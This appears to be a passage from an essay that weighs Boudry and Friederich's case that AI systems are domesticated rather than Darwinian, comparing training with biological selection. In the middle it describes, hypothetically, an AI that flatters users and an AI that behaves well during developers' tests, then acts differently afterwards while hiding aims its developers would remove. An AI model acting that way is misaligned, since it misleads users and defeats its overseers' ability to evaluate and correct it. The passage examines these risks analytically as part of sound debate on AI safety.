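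Training also differs from selection among copies. Usually, software scores a model's output and adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. This changes one set of weights, with no population of rivals leaving more or fewer copies. Boudry argues from this difference that today's models do not deceive people in the biological sense. A moth's genes for misleading wing markings spread because the markings fool predators, but a deployed model does not leave more copies by fooling its user.

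This is a good argument against reading selfish motives into every false answer, but it does not show that the behaviour is harmless. Training can produce a harmful trait that does nothing to help the model multiply, which would be closer to *Buchnera* losing a gene its aphid needs than to defection. People also choose among finished models, and their choices affect which ones multiply. A model that flattered its users could spread if they preferred it, whatever had produced the flattery in training.

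Foresight is a larger problem for the biological models, which assume that a replicator can't anticipate how its host will respond. A root bacterium can't foresee that the plant will punish it for failing to fix nitrogen. An advanced AI system might work out how developers test models, behave well during the tests and act differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because a system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them. But a system would have reason to hide any aim that its developers would remove if they noticed it, and training could produce such an aim without natural selection. They accept that this deception could be catastrophic but set it aside because it would not be Darwinian, so their case for domestication doesn't cover it.

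They also expect very capable AI systems to plan their own improvements rather than change through blind selection. That might prevent the slow evolution of selfishness, but the improvements would serve whatever aims the systems already had.

Foresight could also make cooperation easier. Reciprocity requires recognising partners and remembering past dealings, which AI systems with memory files can do. People and AI systems could therefore, in principle, make agreements that an aphid and its bacteria cannot. People would still need a way to check that a system kept its side of an agreement when it believed nobody was watching.
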